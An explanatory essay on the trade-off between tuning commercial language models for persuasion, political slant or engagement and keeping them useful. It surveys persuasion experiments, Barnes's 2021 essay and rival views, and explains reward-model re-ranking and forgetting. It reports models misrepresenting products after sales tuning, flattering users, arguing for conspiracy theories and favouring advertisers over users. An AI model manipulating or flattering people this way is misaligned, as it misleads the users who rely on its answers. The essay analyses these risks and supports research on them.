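# The trade-off between persuasive power and general usefulness in commercial language models

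## What is being traded, and how a model is tuned for it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to these models as general assistants, and other businesses use them to build tutors, companions, customer-service agents and shop assistants. After basic training, a company can still adjust how its model behaves, and some adjustments it might want would serve the company more than the user. It could tune the model to sell, to win votes, to lean towards one political outlook, or to keep people chatting. If such tuning also made the model worse at ordinary work, the company would have a commercial reason to hold back, which would give users some protection even without a law. The AI researcher Beth Barnes discussed that possibility in a 2021 essay. Whether the protection is real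 depends on what the tuning improves, what it makes worse, and whether a company can get the first without the second.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Later researchers have borrowed terms from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. The paper defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception, as when a salesman plays on a customer's fear of missing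 out without saying anything untrue.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point to a harder case, the selective use of facts, where every statement is true but the selection misleads. They also note that ordinary definitions of lying require an intention to mislead, which is awkward to attribute to a language model, so they ask instead where the behaviour came from. A model may have learned it from persuasive writing in its training data, been rewarded for persuading during training, or produced it in response to an instruction. A company controls the rewards and its product's standing instructions.

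Persuasion here means changing what a person believes or does through communication, whether by good reasons or bad ones. This broad sense is useful for studying the trade-off because a training signal that counts sales or changed opinions rises either way. Whether the model has also become more manipulative must be measured separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and how much 10,101 participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. They found that the first did not consistently predict the second.

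### Three aims and two kinds of usefulness

A company might tune a model for persuasion, for an ideological slant (a consistent lean towards one political or moral outlook), or for engagement, measured in minutes spent, messages sent or return visits. These aims can conflict. A slanted model may persuade nobody, a companion app can keep someone talking for hours without changing their opinions, and a good sales agent may try to end the conversation quickly.

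"Usefulness", the other side of the trade, covers two qualities that people tend to conflate. General ability is how well a model does on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Reliability is how often its answers are right in realistic conversation, including when the user is upset or mistaken. A model can have the first without the second because tests leave out the pressures of real conversation. A multiple-choice medical exam doesn't include a user who insists that the answer is B, is frightened, or is about to buy something. After tuning, a model can keep all the medical knowledge it needs to pass and still tell a frightened person what he wants to hear, because the tuning changed only when the model uses that knowledge. Even without such tuning, performance on hard tasks is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news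 summary of that year's international expert review, describes general-purpose models that excel in complex settings and fail at counting objects. A company that checked only its benchmark scores after tuning could therefore miss a loss of reliability that its customers encountered every day.

### From text predictor to shop assistant

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009. The output includes the right answer, but the model has not yet been trained to treat the words as a question and stop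 after answering it.

Developers tune a model during post-training, which Lambert divides into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches conversation format and basic instruction-following; preference fine-tuning, which adjusts style and other qualities that people can recognise more easily than define; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Suppose an online shop uses this sort of chat model to answer customers and wants it to sell more. A customer asks whether a kettle is quiet. The product page has no information about noise.

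The simplest option is to add an instruction, hidden from the customer, that tells the assistant to be persuasive. This requires no training. If it is too weak, the shop can try supervised fine-tuning, which means collecting past conversations that ended in a purchase and training the model to reproduce the assistant's replies. The model learns whatever those replies had in common, including habits that had nothing to do with the sale, since some customers would have bought the kettle anyway.

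A more pointed tool is a reward model, which is a second model whose only job is to score replies. In the standard recipe people compare two replies, and training pushes the score of the one they prefer above the score of the other. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns a gap in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

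Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The shop does not need raters, because it can use its sales records to train the scorer to predict, from the conversation so far, whether a given reply will end in a purchase.

Once the shop has a reward model, it can use re-ranking. The assistant drafts a dozen replies to the kettle question, the reward model scores them, and the customer sees only the one with the highest score. The assistant might admit in one draft that the page gives no noise figure and talk about peaceful mornings in another. If talk of peaceful mornings sells kettles, the customer sees the second draft. Re-ranking doesn't change the assistant's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), so the shop can get the original assistant back, with all its abilities, by switching off the reward model.

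Preference optimisation alters the model's weights to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. It uses either reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores or a direct method that learns from the pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits side effects such as forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new.

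The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) treats shopping chatbots and sales agents as an established line of work, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came close to building the assistant just described. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,024 descriptions of electronics from Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers with different personas, who each gave their thoughts and chose a pitch. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments, reasoning that a comment carries more information than a vote. They repeated the procedure for election messages, with simulated voters, and for social media posts, with simulated users whose engagement the model competed to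 win.

### Measuring a changed mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on persuasion tuning and shows most clearly how to measure its effect. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with some statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the same statements again. A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation in between. The persuasive effect is the average final rating of those who had the conversation minus that of the control group, in percentage points. If the control group ends at 50 and the others at 58, the effect is 8 points.

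Researchers use a control group because people give different answers to the same question ten minutes apart for many reasons, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the change to the model. They still collect the opening rating because adjusting for each person's starting point makes the estimate more precise.

In these experiments, an instruction simply to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.34 points, and an instruction to use many facts and much evidence produced 10.60. The gain is a little over 2 points, or 27%. Headlines use the percentage, which is easy to mistake for a gain in points.

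Hackenburg and colleagues tested several tuning methods on political argument. Supervised fine-tuning on some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the persuasiveness of two open Llama models by 0.26 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Using a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn added 2.32 points. This lifted the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added an average of only 0.63 points to commercial models that their developers had already post-trained heavily, perhaps because those models' candidate replies are too similar for the choice to matter much. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

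Figures from different experiments are hard to compare directly. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the effect they measured is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder baseline to beat. They also asked participants to commit to action, in one task with money, since people can move an opinion slider without committing to anything and retailers care about purchases. Averages can also hide differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half hardly changed their opinion, while the rest changed theirs a lot in the early turns and then moved part of the way back.

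### Simulated listeners

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as letting a model practise fraud on them. Many tests therefore use a second language model as the listener. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automated tests, seven of which need a simulated listener, on the same fifteen models. The tests ranked the models in different orders, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Average agreement between the eight tests that gave stable results was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Across the nine tests, seven different models came first.

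Part of the disagreement came from refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 declined every round of a game in which it had to trick the listener into saying a codeword. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when instructed to argue for false claims, corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. A low score can therefore mean that a model was able to persuade but unwilling to. This matters to a company tuning its own model, because the company can train the unwillingness away.

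Dementaviciute and colleagues used one simulated listener for nearly everything and warn that people may respond differently. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tests this directly with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite challenges, and publicly mark any reply that changed their mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the original poster and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The models' agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that shortfall may be noise, since each verdict records one stranger's reaction, which another person might not predict well either. But noise does not explain all of it, because replies that introduced new material did better with people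 and worse with the models, which favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

The choice of listener can reverse a result. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a naive persuader moved an ordinary simulated listener slightly towards its side, but moved a more structured one, which tracked a network of linked beliefs, slightly away. The structured listener's conversations also looked more human, scoring 81 out of 100, compared with 65 for the ordinary listener's and 80 for real people's, although the judge was a language model.

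So a shop that trains its assistant on simulated customers gets one that is good at selling to simulated customers, and it has to check whether the assistant also works on real people. El and Zou found that real people and simulated customers had similar preferences, though they didn't test actual purchases. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama before training and one from after, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it about 56% of the time.

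### When a loss counts as a cost

A chart can show the options, with sales along the bottom and reliability up the side. Each dot is one way the shop could build the assistant, such as with a particular prompt, a particular fine-tuning set, or a re-ranker with twelve or fifty candidates. One dot beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The dots that no other dot beats form the frontier (the term is unrelated to "frontier models", the industry's name for the most capable models). An assistant inside the frontier can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, but an assistant on it can sell more only by becoming less reliable.

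Persuasiveness trades off against reliability only if no available method raises one without lowering the other, and one tuned model that got worse is not enough to establish that. After the simpler version of El and Zou's training, the share of the Qwen model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its success with simulated customers improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama did sell better, and in the version that learned from customers' comments its misrepresentations rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. (One pitch from that version described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no such material.) A different method, which discarded every pitch at odds with the product page before training on the successful ones, might or might not have sold just as well with fewer misrepresentations.

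Persuasive power and usefulness can improve together when the starting point is inside the frontier. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports an experiment by Vahidov and Carbonneau in which agents built on language models negotiated higher prices for phone plans than scripted agents did. Customers also rated the language-model agents as fairer and were more inclined to come back. Both measures could improve because the scripted agents were bad at selling phone plans.

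*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measured the trade-off between honesty and sales. A Llama-3.1-8B salesman held three-round conversations with a simulated buyer and was scored on both. Different personality prompts produced a curve on which more honesty meant fewer sales. The experimenters then steered the salesman towards honesty by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it ran. Steering usually reduced sales, but by less than prompting did for the same level of honesty, so the whole curve moved outwards. Part of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the use of prompts. The experiment covered only one small model and one artificial customer. Steering towards honesty also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 61.3% to 59.4%, so some of the improvement may have come from a loss of general knowledge that a chart of sales against honesty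 doesn't show.

One method that makes a model more persuasive without harming anything else is enough to show that the trade-off can be avoided up to that level of persuasiveness. If many methods all do harm, that only makes a real trade-off more likely. The answer can also differ by company and by year. For example, a small company with one engineer may face a loss that a leading lab already knows how to avoid.

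## Three views on whether usefulness restrains persuasion

Tuning a model to persuade may make it worse at other tasks. Whether that deters a company depends on how much worse the model gets, whether customers notice, and whether they go elsewhere. Writers on the subject take three positions. The first is that the loss is large and visible, so customers leave and companies hold back. The second is that there is hardly any loss, so nothing about the product itself deters companies. The third is that the model does get worse, but mainly in ways that customers don't notice and standard tests don't measure, so competition pushes companies towards the tuning anyway.

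Parts of all three appear in Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which she published a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Why persuading is cheaper to train than explaining

Barnes drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, though she said the essay didn't necessarily represent his views. She worried mainly that an AI that was very good at passing on ideologies could help an authoritarian government stay in power indefinitely, or split society into groups that could no longer cooperate. She was unsure how seriously to take this threat, and put it at perhaps a tenth the size of the more familiar threat of AI systems pursuing their own goals and escaping human control.

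Barnes did not think people were easy to manipulate. Humans evolved among other humans who stood to gain by manipulating them, so she expected few easy tricks to remain, and she read the research on canvassing and propaganda as showing small effects. Human persuaders are limited by time. A canvasser gets a few minutes on the doorstep, while a companion app or an assistant can talk to the same person every day for years. She compared the possible effect to that of a charismatic and opinionated partner.

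Barnes's argument about training costs bears most directly on commercial models. To train a model to persuade, a developer can pay people to chat with it and ask whether it changed their minds. She calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations. To train a model to explain things correctly, the developer has to know whether each explanation was correct, and an ordinary rater often can't tell. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs an hour to check one explanation, the same budget buys one million checked explanations, a thirtieth as many. A developer who uses ordinary raters instead will reward convincing explanations equally, whether they are right or wrong.

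Barnes noted that what people say straight after a conversation is easy to collect but may not match what they really believe or later do. Follow-up surveys would help, but they cost more. Correctness, the other side of her comparison, has become easier to reward in mathematics and programming since 2021 because of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. No automatic check exists for advice about a marriage or a mortgage. One commenter on the essay thought the gap was widest in philosophy, where raters can report a change of mind as easily as anywhere else, but nobody agrees on what makes an explanation correct.

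The comparison concerns the price of training data and doesn't show that a model loses other abilities when it learns to persuade. It does suggest how a company could end up with a persuasive model by accident. If the company trains on customers' reactions and takes them at face value, it rewards whatever pleases customers. Barnes expected such a model to tell people what they want to hear and confirm their misconceptions.

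### Two of Barnes's futures

Barnes wrote pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios for both five and ten years ahead, and the five-year mark has now arrived.

In the central scenario, companies improve their assistants mainly from user feedback. They give some attention to accuracy, but the feedback is a poor guide to truth. On contentious topics, users give the best ratings to an assistant that argues well for what they already think and presents a weak version of the other side, so assistants learn to do that. Regulators demand that AI systems explain their answers but don't define a correct explanation, so companies train models to give reasons that sound plausible. By the tenth year it is fairly obvious that assistants flatter users on questions where they can't easily check the answer, but nobody makes a real effort to fix it.

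In the optimistic scenario, researchers concentrate on helping models understand things and answer well, and companies steer assistants away from controversial topics. Independent groups write standards for truthfulness, which industry bodies or governments enforce. Most people prefer certified assistants, and most install browser extensions that filter out content from any source that isn't a certified human or AI. Certified assistants become widely accepted partly because they are cautious, often reporting what different groups say instead of giving a verdict.

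The users in the central scenario have ample opportunity to notice the flattery, but they stay because the assistant keeps track of their information and connects them to other services, which makes leaving tedious. Customers can therefore notice a fault in a product and still keep using it. In the optimistic scenario, they do choose the more truthful product, but only after someone else has tested it and an industry body or a government has enforced the standard. Barnes's optimistic scenario relies on rules as well as customers' preferences, so it supports the market-restraint view less than it first appears to.

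### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in a comment on the essay that Barnes had concentrated on exotic possibilities, such as irresistible chatbots, and neglected ordinary ones that were bad enough. He described a world without impressive chatbots in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper, so that one censor with a good model does work that once took hundreds or thousands. Editors, speechwriters and designers of recommendation algorithms use the same tools to make their material more persuasive. If an hour a week of partisan content moved people two percentile points along the political spectrum in 2020, an hour a week of the new content moves them four. Kokotajlo thought this could happen by 2026 with existing language-model techniques.

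In this scenario, the people the model influences are not its customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. A government that uses a model to delete posts is the customer, and it may be satisfied with the product. A newspaper reader doesn't know which model helped with the editorial. Even if pressure from customers restrains the makers of general assistants, it doesn't protect people affected by someone else's use of an assistant.

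In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about his 2021 forecasts, which included a great increase in AI propaganda and separate internets for rival political camps. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had grown less than he feared. He suggested that it had become unfashionable for technology companies to favour a political side, and that they now hedge their bets between parties. Collier thought that high-quality training text pulls all models towards similar views, so developers find it hard to build in a slant even when they want one. But Kokotajlo also thought it possible that the effect was as big as he had predicted and that nobody could see it, because a competent propagandist would give a model only a very slight tilt.

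The scarcity of obvious AI propaganda is weak evidence for any of the three views, because each fits a different explanation of it. Propaganda may be scarce because slanting a model is difficult and spoils it, which would favour the market-restraint view. It may be scarce because political fashion has changed, which is the kind of restraint the cheap-persuasion view relies on. Or models may be slanted in ways people don't notice, as the hidden-cost view would predict.

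Two other commenters on Barnes's essay disagreed about whether persuasion is profitable. One said that decades of testing in direct-response marketing, such as sales letters and online sales advertisements, had shown which arguments make people buy. The other replied that the effects are tiny in rigorous studies, and cited one covering 2.2 billion Google advertisements. If the sceptic is right, companies have little to gain from persuasion tuning and might not bother with it, regardless of its effect on usefulness. Barnes inferred a large incentive from the roughly $400 billion that businesses spent on digital advertising in 2020, but that spending reflects advertisers' hopes rather than their results. All three views assume that influence is valuable to the company that has it.

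### The market-restraint view

1. Providers of general assistants earn most of their money from people and firms that need correct work.
2. Tuning a model to persuade, or to lean politically, makes that work worse, and the provider can't confine the damage to the conversations in which it wants influence.
3. Customers notice, through their own use or through published tests and embarrassing news stories.
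4. Customers who notice can move to a rival at little cost.
5. The business that the provider loses is worth more than the influence it gains.

Conclusion: providers of general assistants hold back, even where no law requires it.

In Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), Eric Levitz argues that AI companies have a commercial reason to keep their models accurate. Social media companies sell attention, so a popular falsehood doesn't hurt their business. AI companies mainly sell work, and a law firm won't pay for inaccurate summaries of case law, however entertaining they are. Levitz grants that OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle build models that are accurate for businesses and flattering for everyone else, but he thinks that in practice a company can hardly add political bias "without sabotaging its commercial utility".

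Levitz was presenting a case that two other writers had made. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, argues that language models pull people towards a shared picture of reality, because developers train them on much the same text and they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user adds context. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls them "a technocratising force", meaning that they return influence to experts. According to a summary of his essay by the website AI Productivity, Williams also argues that users of all political views need reliable information, and that a demonstrably biased model damages its company's reputation.

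Hanania (2026), a columnist at UnHerd, defends the second premise by analogy with people. Two intelligent, well-informed people who want the truth may disagree about politics, but they will probably disagree less than two people picked at random, and neither will believe just anything. He doubts that a developer could build a model that codes well and reasons well on most subjects but ranks a partisan social media account above the established press. As evidence, he cites the trouble Google and Elon Musk's xAI had when they tried to steer their models politically.

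Hanania supports the premises about customers with examples from shopping. Conservative influencers promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" in 2021 that turned out to be a rebranded Android phone normally sold for $119. He writes that a right-wing alternative to Amazon attracted almost nobody because Republicans also want their shoes delivered quickly. He concludes that people will choose the most useful and affordable model and ignore its politics. But this can also count against the view, because if buyers ignore politics, a company has little to gain from advertising a slant but also little to lose from a mild one, as long as the product works well. Hanania adds that nobody asks for brainwashing, so partisan writers present themselves as simply telling the truth, but a company could present a slanted model the same way. If his argument is right, an assistant openly sold as propaganda would fail,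 but a concealed slant would fail only if customers could detect it.

These writers focus on factual accuracy and political slant. They mostly just imply that customers would also punish a model for being too good at selling them things or for keeping them talking too long. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a law firm that would drop an assistant over one invented court case might never notice the same assistant nudging its staff towards a more expensive subscription.

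### The cheap-persuasion view

1. Persuading people takes knowledge, a grasp of the other person's reasoning and clear writing, all of which companies improve anyway because customers pay for them.
2. A company that wants more persuasive power can add it with an instruction, a re-ranker or a modest round of training.
3. The addition leaves the model's other work intact, or the company can switch it off wherever it would do damage.
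4. A company won't give up a profitable practice in order to avoid a loss that it doesn't suffer.

Conclusion: only social norms, law or the company's own values restrain it.

The view needs only one of its opening premises, because persuasive power takes little extra effort to obtain whether it comes with general ability or from a small addition. Barnes leaned towards the small addition. She guessed that much of the skill of persuading most people is standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and a convincing show of empathy and of belonging to the listener's group, none of which requires careful argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Companion Piece*, quotes researchers who expect near-term gains in persuasion to come more from post-training than from larger models or personalisation. That supports the second premise. It counts slightly against the first, because larger models are generally more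 capable.

If the first premise is right, a company that wanted a less persuasive assistant would have to make it less knowledgeable or less articulate, or train it to decline certain requests. Any of these changes would make the assistant less useful, so commercial pressure would favor more persuasive assistants, contrary to the market-restraint view.

The third premise directly counters Levitz's claim that bias spoils a model for business. A company can make the same model behave differently for different tasks, using a re-ranker on the sales page and leaving it off for the accounts department's questions. Hanania concedes that today's models can already play an effective partisan on request, and he rests his case on the lack of buyers for one.

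If usefulness doesn't restrain companies, comparable models should behave differently when their makers have different policies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report such a difference in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Several leading models argued effectively for conspiracy theories when instructed to, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

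Barnes's recommendations make most sense on this view, since there would be less reason to make them if customers could be relied on to demand the same things. She asked the leading laboratories to forbid persuasive and manipulative uses of their products, to avoid training on naive customer feedback, and to establish a norm of aligning models with the truth instead of with a particular set of values. She also suggested that they measure truthfulness, set goals for it and eventually offer guarantees, starting in narrow areas.

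Norms can change quickly, however. In Collier's interview, Kokotajlo observed that some technology companies had gone from leaning left to supporting Donald Trump within a few years, so restraint that depends on the political climate may not outlast it. Law may be a steadier restraint. Matthews thinks the prospect of paying large sums to people harmed by a model is already pushing companies to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). If he is right, liability gives companies a reason to act even when they aren't losing customers.

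### The hidden-cost view

1. Tuning for persuasion, approval or engagement makes a model less reliable in some conversations, especially when the user is upset, mistaken, about to buy something or unable to check the answer.
2. Standard tests and most everyday tasks leave such conversations out, so the model still looks as good as before.
3. Users who get a worse answer often can't tell, and some prefer it.
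4. The gains, such as sales, renewals and return visits, show up in the company's figures at once.
5. A company that forgoes these gains falls behind rivals that don't.

Conclusion: competition rewards the tuning even though it makes the model worse.

This argument restates Barnes's central scenario, and her definition of a moderately persuasive assistant explains how it could work. She described such an assistant as highly competent on matters of daily life where the user knows the truth. The user repeatedly finds it right, comes to trust it more than his friends on questions he can't check, and lets it filter his news. Competition can improve the assistant on everything customers check, and each improvement makes them more willing to believe what it says about things they don't check.

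Hanania describes the same transfer of trust and welcomes it. When his car was dripping fluid, ChatGPT correctly identified the air conditioning as the cause. He argues that people who rely on a model for help with studying, health and travel will find it hard to stop trusting it on politics. That trust is good for users if the model is reliable on politics, but a correct answer about a car doesn't show whether it is.

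*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses an economic model to show why even wary users may lose out. In the model, an AI knows more than the user about some fact that matters to him. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what he would like to believe. Naive users mistake the tilt for information. Sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for it, but they still learn less because the AI's messages vary less with the facts. For example, an adviser might tell a policy's supporters that it is working, whether it works well, a little or not at all. A supporter who knows the adviser's habit won't be fooled, but he still can't find out which is true.

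The view also depends on customers not objecting. Its supporters can cite the same experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which people rated the model that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative than the one that argued against it. The view also depends on models serving the company at the user's expense. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested did so in many conflicts over advertising.

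Several writers expect commercial incentives to encourage manipulation. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier 2026), by a security expert and a data scientist, treats the arrival of advertising in chatbots as a sign that AI companies will profit from manipulating users on behalf of advertisers and investors. Mowshowitz expects companies to use personalisation by default, as social media companies do, to maximise engagement. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel, who study polarisation, call the claim that chatbots moderate opinion "seductive" and reject it. Even Vox, which made the case for market restraint, warns that a company struggling to win business customers might maximise sycophancy instead. Kokotajlo reported that somebody at OpenAI thought the product teams were basically training ChatGPT to retain users and sell upgrades.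 That is one employee's opinion at second hand, and OpenAI's training records would be much better evidence.

The view's weak point is that the hidden drawbacks may not stay hidden. Once a researcher builds a test for the neglected conversations and newspapers publish the scores, customers can use them to compare products, and the second premise begins to fail. Barnes's truthfulness certificates would deliberately give customers this kind of information. The view then depends on the claim that people prefer a flattering answer even when they know it is flattery.

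### The questions that divide the views

Each view could be right about a different product. One might hold for an assistant sold to a firm that audits every answer, and another for a companion app that a lonely person talks to at night. But the views predict different answers to seven factual questions.

1. Does a model that a company has tuned to persuade lose general ability? The market-restraint view gains most from a clear drop in test scores that appears with every tuning method. If scores hold steady, that view loses its simplest argument, but the result doesn't decide between the other two, which both expect it.

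2. Does persuasion depend on saying false things? If it does, buyers who need accuracy have a reason to avoid persuasive models, which favours market restraint. If a model can persuade just as well while it sticks to the truth, persuasion is cheap. An increase in falsehoods that listeners fail to notice, or even reward, would point to a hidden cost.

3. Do answers get worse for users who are upset or mistaken while test scores stay the same? This pattern is the clearest sign of a hidden cost. Equal reliability in both kinds of conversation, after tuning that really did increase persuasion, would favour the cheap-persuasion view.

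4. Does training on approval or engagement cause such a loss when nobody intends it? If so, companies can drift into the hidden-cost outcome just by following their own usage figures. If a developer can remove the loss with a simple correction and keep the approval, the cost is avoidable, and what matters is whether the developer chooses to make the correction.

5. Does a political slant spoil unrelated work? The market-restraint view needs the damage to spread from politics to the tasks that customers pay for, and to do so even when the slant is slight, since a crude one embarrasses its maker anyway. A slant that stays within political answers costs the company little. Whether it then counts as cheap or as a hidden cost depends on whether it makes those political answers less accurate.

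6. Do customers notice a loss, and do those who notice leave? These need separate measurements, because the users in Barnes's central scenario could see the flattery and stayed. Market restraint requires both. If customers can't see the loss, or see it and stay, the hidden-cost view gains, while the cheap-persuasion view predicts that there is little for them to notice.

7. Does a company's behaviour follow from how it earns its money? If firms that sell finished work hold back while firms that live on advertising or attention do not, then market restraint is real but covers only part of the industry, and the hidden-cost view may describe the rest. If companies with the same source of income behave differently because they answer to different laws or hold different values, the cheap-persuasion view has the better explanation.

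## Whether persuasion training weakens a model's other abilities

A language model uses the same weights to describe a kettle, do arithmetic and follow instructions, so a training step that improves its sales talk can alter all its other abilities. If the training data contain no arithmetic, nothing in the process corrects the model's arithmetic when it gets worse.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem in a tiny model with 2 million weights. They taught it to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to add and keep only the last three digits. Each time it learned a new task, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed. In a second run, they had the model write out examples of the old tasks before each new one and mixed those examples into the training, and it forgot nothing.

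That model had room for all four tasks, but some models are nearly full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. Small models are cheap to run, so companies often train them on far more text than would be economical if training were the only cost. When the researchers trained a small model on more Spanish after it had been trained on 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight, its Spanish could improve without its English getting worse. A model of the same size that had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight lost some English for every gain in Spanish. A company that tunes a small, heavily trained model is therefore more likely to face a trade-off than one that tunes a large model with spare capacity.

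### Drift from the original model

Forgetting also depends on how far training moves the model's behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies:

divergence of P from Q = sum over all replies of P(reply) × ln(P(reply) / Q(reply))

Suppose a customer asks whether the kettle is quiet. Half the time, the original assistant says that the page has no noise figure, and the other half it talks about peaceful mornings. After tuning, it gives the second answer 90% of the time. The tuned assistant's divergence from the original is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical models have a divergence of zero.

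Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. The divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model had lost elsewhere. (They put the original model in the place of P, which gives somewhat different numbers.) A simple curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image-recognition network where they could measure more exactly. If this holds for persuasion, a company could predict forgetting fairly well from the model's sales conversations, before testing its other abilities.

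They also found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate replies that somebody else chose, which may be very different from anything it would have written. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own replies and makes the successful ones more likely. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and traced it to training on the model's own current output. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most of their comparisons. Training on replies that the model had written before training began was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it.

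Both teams rewarded correct answers, and a reward for sales might change a model in stranger ways. Still, training the shop's assistant to copy a star salesman's transcripts probably carries a greater risk of weakening its other abilities than rewarding the assistant's own best drafts.

### What limits the loss

Developers often fine-tune a model by adding a small adapter and leaving the original weights frozen. One layer of a model might contain a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), learns two thin grids, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the frozen grid. The developer trains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as in the original grid.

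Although an adapter is small, it can change the whole layer, because the product of its two thin grids has an entry for every weight in the big one. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) fitted adapters to four Qwen 2.5 models and trained them on harmless writing tasks such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, with only 1,000 examples per task. Average scores on six general tests of knowledge, coding, common sense and instruction-following fell by 15.4 points. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 20.9 points and finished slightly below where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had started.

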